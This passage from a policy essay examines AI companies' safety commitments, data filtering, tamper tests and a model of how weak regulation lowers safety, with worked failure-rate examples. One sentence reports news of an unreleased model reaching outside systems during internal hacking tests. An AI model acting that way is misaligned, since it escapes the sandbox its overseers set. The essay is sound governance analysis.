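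Anthropic's policy comes closer to setting minimum levels. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company promises to maintain or strengthen its protections against chemical and biological weapons, though it reserves the right to change the details. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose, controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, and rewards for people who report ways round them.

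Under the policy, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that describes its safeguards. It promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to report noteworthy changes and discuss what they mean for overall risk. Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy, so a small cut in monitoring might go unreported.

Outside checks are more limited. Anthropic must get an external review of a report only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits important information, or if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. A separate yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy does not mention data filtering, so it does not limit the credit given to a filter or require an unfiltered model for comparison. Anthropic's 2024 plans described four layers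 of protection, all of which work only while the model is hosted: access controls, classifiers that act immediately, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to new jailbreaks.

OpenAI manages its most serious risks under its Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach. The newer document applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss before release covered much of what tested credit would require, but running them did not commit the company to repeating them for later models. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting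 its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal hacking tests.

Meta itself judged that Muse Spark Open met its framework's thresholds for release, and on the day it published the weights, it said the full evaluation report would be available soon. A tamper test would have to finish before the release.

All these approaches resemble a *safety case*, which other dangerous industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters for filtering because a good argument for a hosted model can fail completely once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues note that resistance to many kinds of tampering can support an argument that a model is unable to do something dangerous. A developer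 could use the comparison model and the worst attack results as evidence in a safety case, and state how much of the argument depends on the filter.

### How long a voluntary promise lasts

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a major promise. Under the earlier policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

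In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It withdrew the pledge because it expected this problem, though it says the situation had not yet arisen. It kept narrower promises to delay a highly capable model, for example if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was fairly sympathetic in its review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but thought the overall effect would depend on what Anthropic and its rivals did next.

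This is only one case, and a pause would cost an AI company more than almost any other promise. Keeping a monitoring team or writing a change log costs far less. Anthropic's new policy includes a promise to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, among the plans the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version of the policy with a record of the changes. Promises that cost less may therefore last longer, and a promise to publish changes at least lets people see when another promise has been dropped. Of the five commitments, the tamper test is the most likely to be dropped, because it can delay a launch just when a competitor is ahead.

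Voluntary commitments can also become law. GovAI counts 11 other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, and says these frameworks helped shape legislation in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers could make the commitments harder to withdraw, but they would have to decide whom to bind, and choosing wrongly could make matters worse.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and both companies can spend money on making it safer.

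A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The general developer does its safety work, the specialist sees the result and adds its own, and they sell the product. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

Let *s*₀ be the level of safety when the general developer hands over the system, and *s*₁ the final level. With simple numbers and revenue shared equally, the companies earn

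general developer: ½*s*₁ − *s*₀²

specialist: ½*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Each company gets half the revenue and pays for its own safety work, which gets more expensive the more of it the company does. Without regulation, each company stops at 0.25, where a little more work would cost as much as it earned, and the final level of safety is 0.5.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. The general developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 even if it receives a system with no safety work, so the general developer does none. The specialist does all the safety work, stops at exactly 0.49, and earns almost nothing. The product becomes slightly less safe, while the general developer profits considerably more than before.

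| Standard | General developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Earnings (developer, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245, 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The loss can be larger. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the final safety level to the standard, so a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety by nearly a quarter. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, because the general developer earns more by ignoring it, and one above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the specialist backfires for every way of sharing the revenue that gives both companies something.

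The last row of the table shows the opposite result, with standards for both companies doubling the level of safety and leaving both better off. The companies could not reach this result through a simple agreement. If the general developer did 0.5 of the work as agreed, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by keeping its promise. The specialist would then make about 0.31 and the general developer 0.125, which is less than the general developer earns with no agreement. The general developer can foresee this, so it doesn't do the extra work. Laufer and colleagues call a legal standard a commitment device because it removes the specialist's option to cheat.

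In such a situation, companies might even ask for regulation. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements on behalf of OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This fits the model, but companies can also support regulation for other reasons, such as their reputation or the hope that rivals will find the rules harder to meet.

### From two companies to two teams

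Inside one AI company, the filtering team acts first, and the people responsible for refusals and monitoring act later. In Laufer and colleagues' model, when there is no safety standard, the second party adds the same amount of safety whatever the first has done. When a standard for the final product is binding, the second party adds only what is missing, so the standard causes each safety improvement by the first party to reduce what the second adds by the same amount.

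A rule that only limits total risk could work the same way at an AI company. Once the filter lowers the estimated risk, the refusals team has less to do to meet the limit. Separate minimums for refusals and monitoring would prevent that, but if they were the only rule, the company might spend less on the filter. Giving the company credit for the risk reduction that tests show the filter achieves gives it a reason to keep filtering well.

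The comparison is loose because the same managers fund both teams and can order both to do more, with no bargaining needed. The conflict returns only if each team protects its own budget and relies on the other for safety. The model also adds the two parties' safety work together, although filters and refusals fail against different attacks. It assumes that customers pay for safety, but most victims of a biological attack would not be customers. The model is useful for predicting the direction in which people will be tempted to change their safety work, but not the size of the change.

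With an open-weight model, one company trains the model and another often hosts it. If a law required only the hosting companies to monitor use, the developer could rely on them and publish a model with weaker data filtering and weaker refusals. People who ran the model themselves would have no monitoring to make up for those weaker safeguards. It would be safer to set standards for both companies.

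### A hosted model and an open-weight model

In this example, the developer of the invented biology model from the table of attack results hosts the model, keeps its weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune it. The developer's minimum level is the old failure rate of 5 per cent. When its testers supply documents, they get dangerous help in 25 per cent of attempts, compared with 60 per cent for the unfiltered comparison model.

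Before filtering, 3 per cent of attempts got dangerous help (0.05 × 0.60). With the filter and unchanged safeguards, 1.25 per cent would. If the developer promises to keep at least half of this reduction, it can relax the other safeguards until the figure reaches 2.125 per cent, which happens when they fail 8.5 per cent of the time. It could then answer more biology questions, and would record the change and the reason in its log.

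If the developer later let customers fine-tune the model, attackers could retrain it and get help in 45 per cent of attempts. To keep half of the smaller gain, the developer would have to bring the failure rate back down to about 5.8 per cent before offering fine-tuning. Tested credit would therefore make the developer tighten its safeguards when the filter became easier to undo.

The developer could serve verified biologists without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a hosted, filtered model to a restricted library of papers. These users would have access to the documents that filtering removed, so the developer would have to monitor them more closely than other users.

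Moonshot, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro with open weights, could set a minimum for refusals and for monitoring on its own service, but neither would bind someone who downloads the weights. It could do more through its licence, by requiring monitoring in the agreement that large hosting businesses already need. Both the hosts and Moonshot would then have duties, as in the version of the backfiring model that works best.

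Moonshot's published scores are for the model without retraining, so tested credit would not yet allow the company to relax other safeguards. In a tamper test, outside specialists would have received the filtered model and a budget, and tried to restore its hacking ability by training it on security exercises like those Moonshot had removed. Restoring it could be fairly cheap, because Moonshot applied the filter so late in training. The company would have had to wait for the results before publishing, and 12 days might not have been enough.

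The comparison model would have required little extra work from Moonshot, which had already scored a version without the filter. An auditor could have repeated those tests and checked that the two versions differed only in the filtered material. Moonshot would also have had to state in a change log whether it had altered refusal training or monitoring since Kimi K3. It had publicly explained why it filtered the security material, and the log would only have required the same kind of explanation for its other safeguards.
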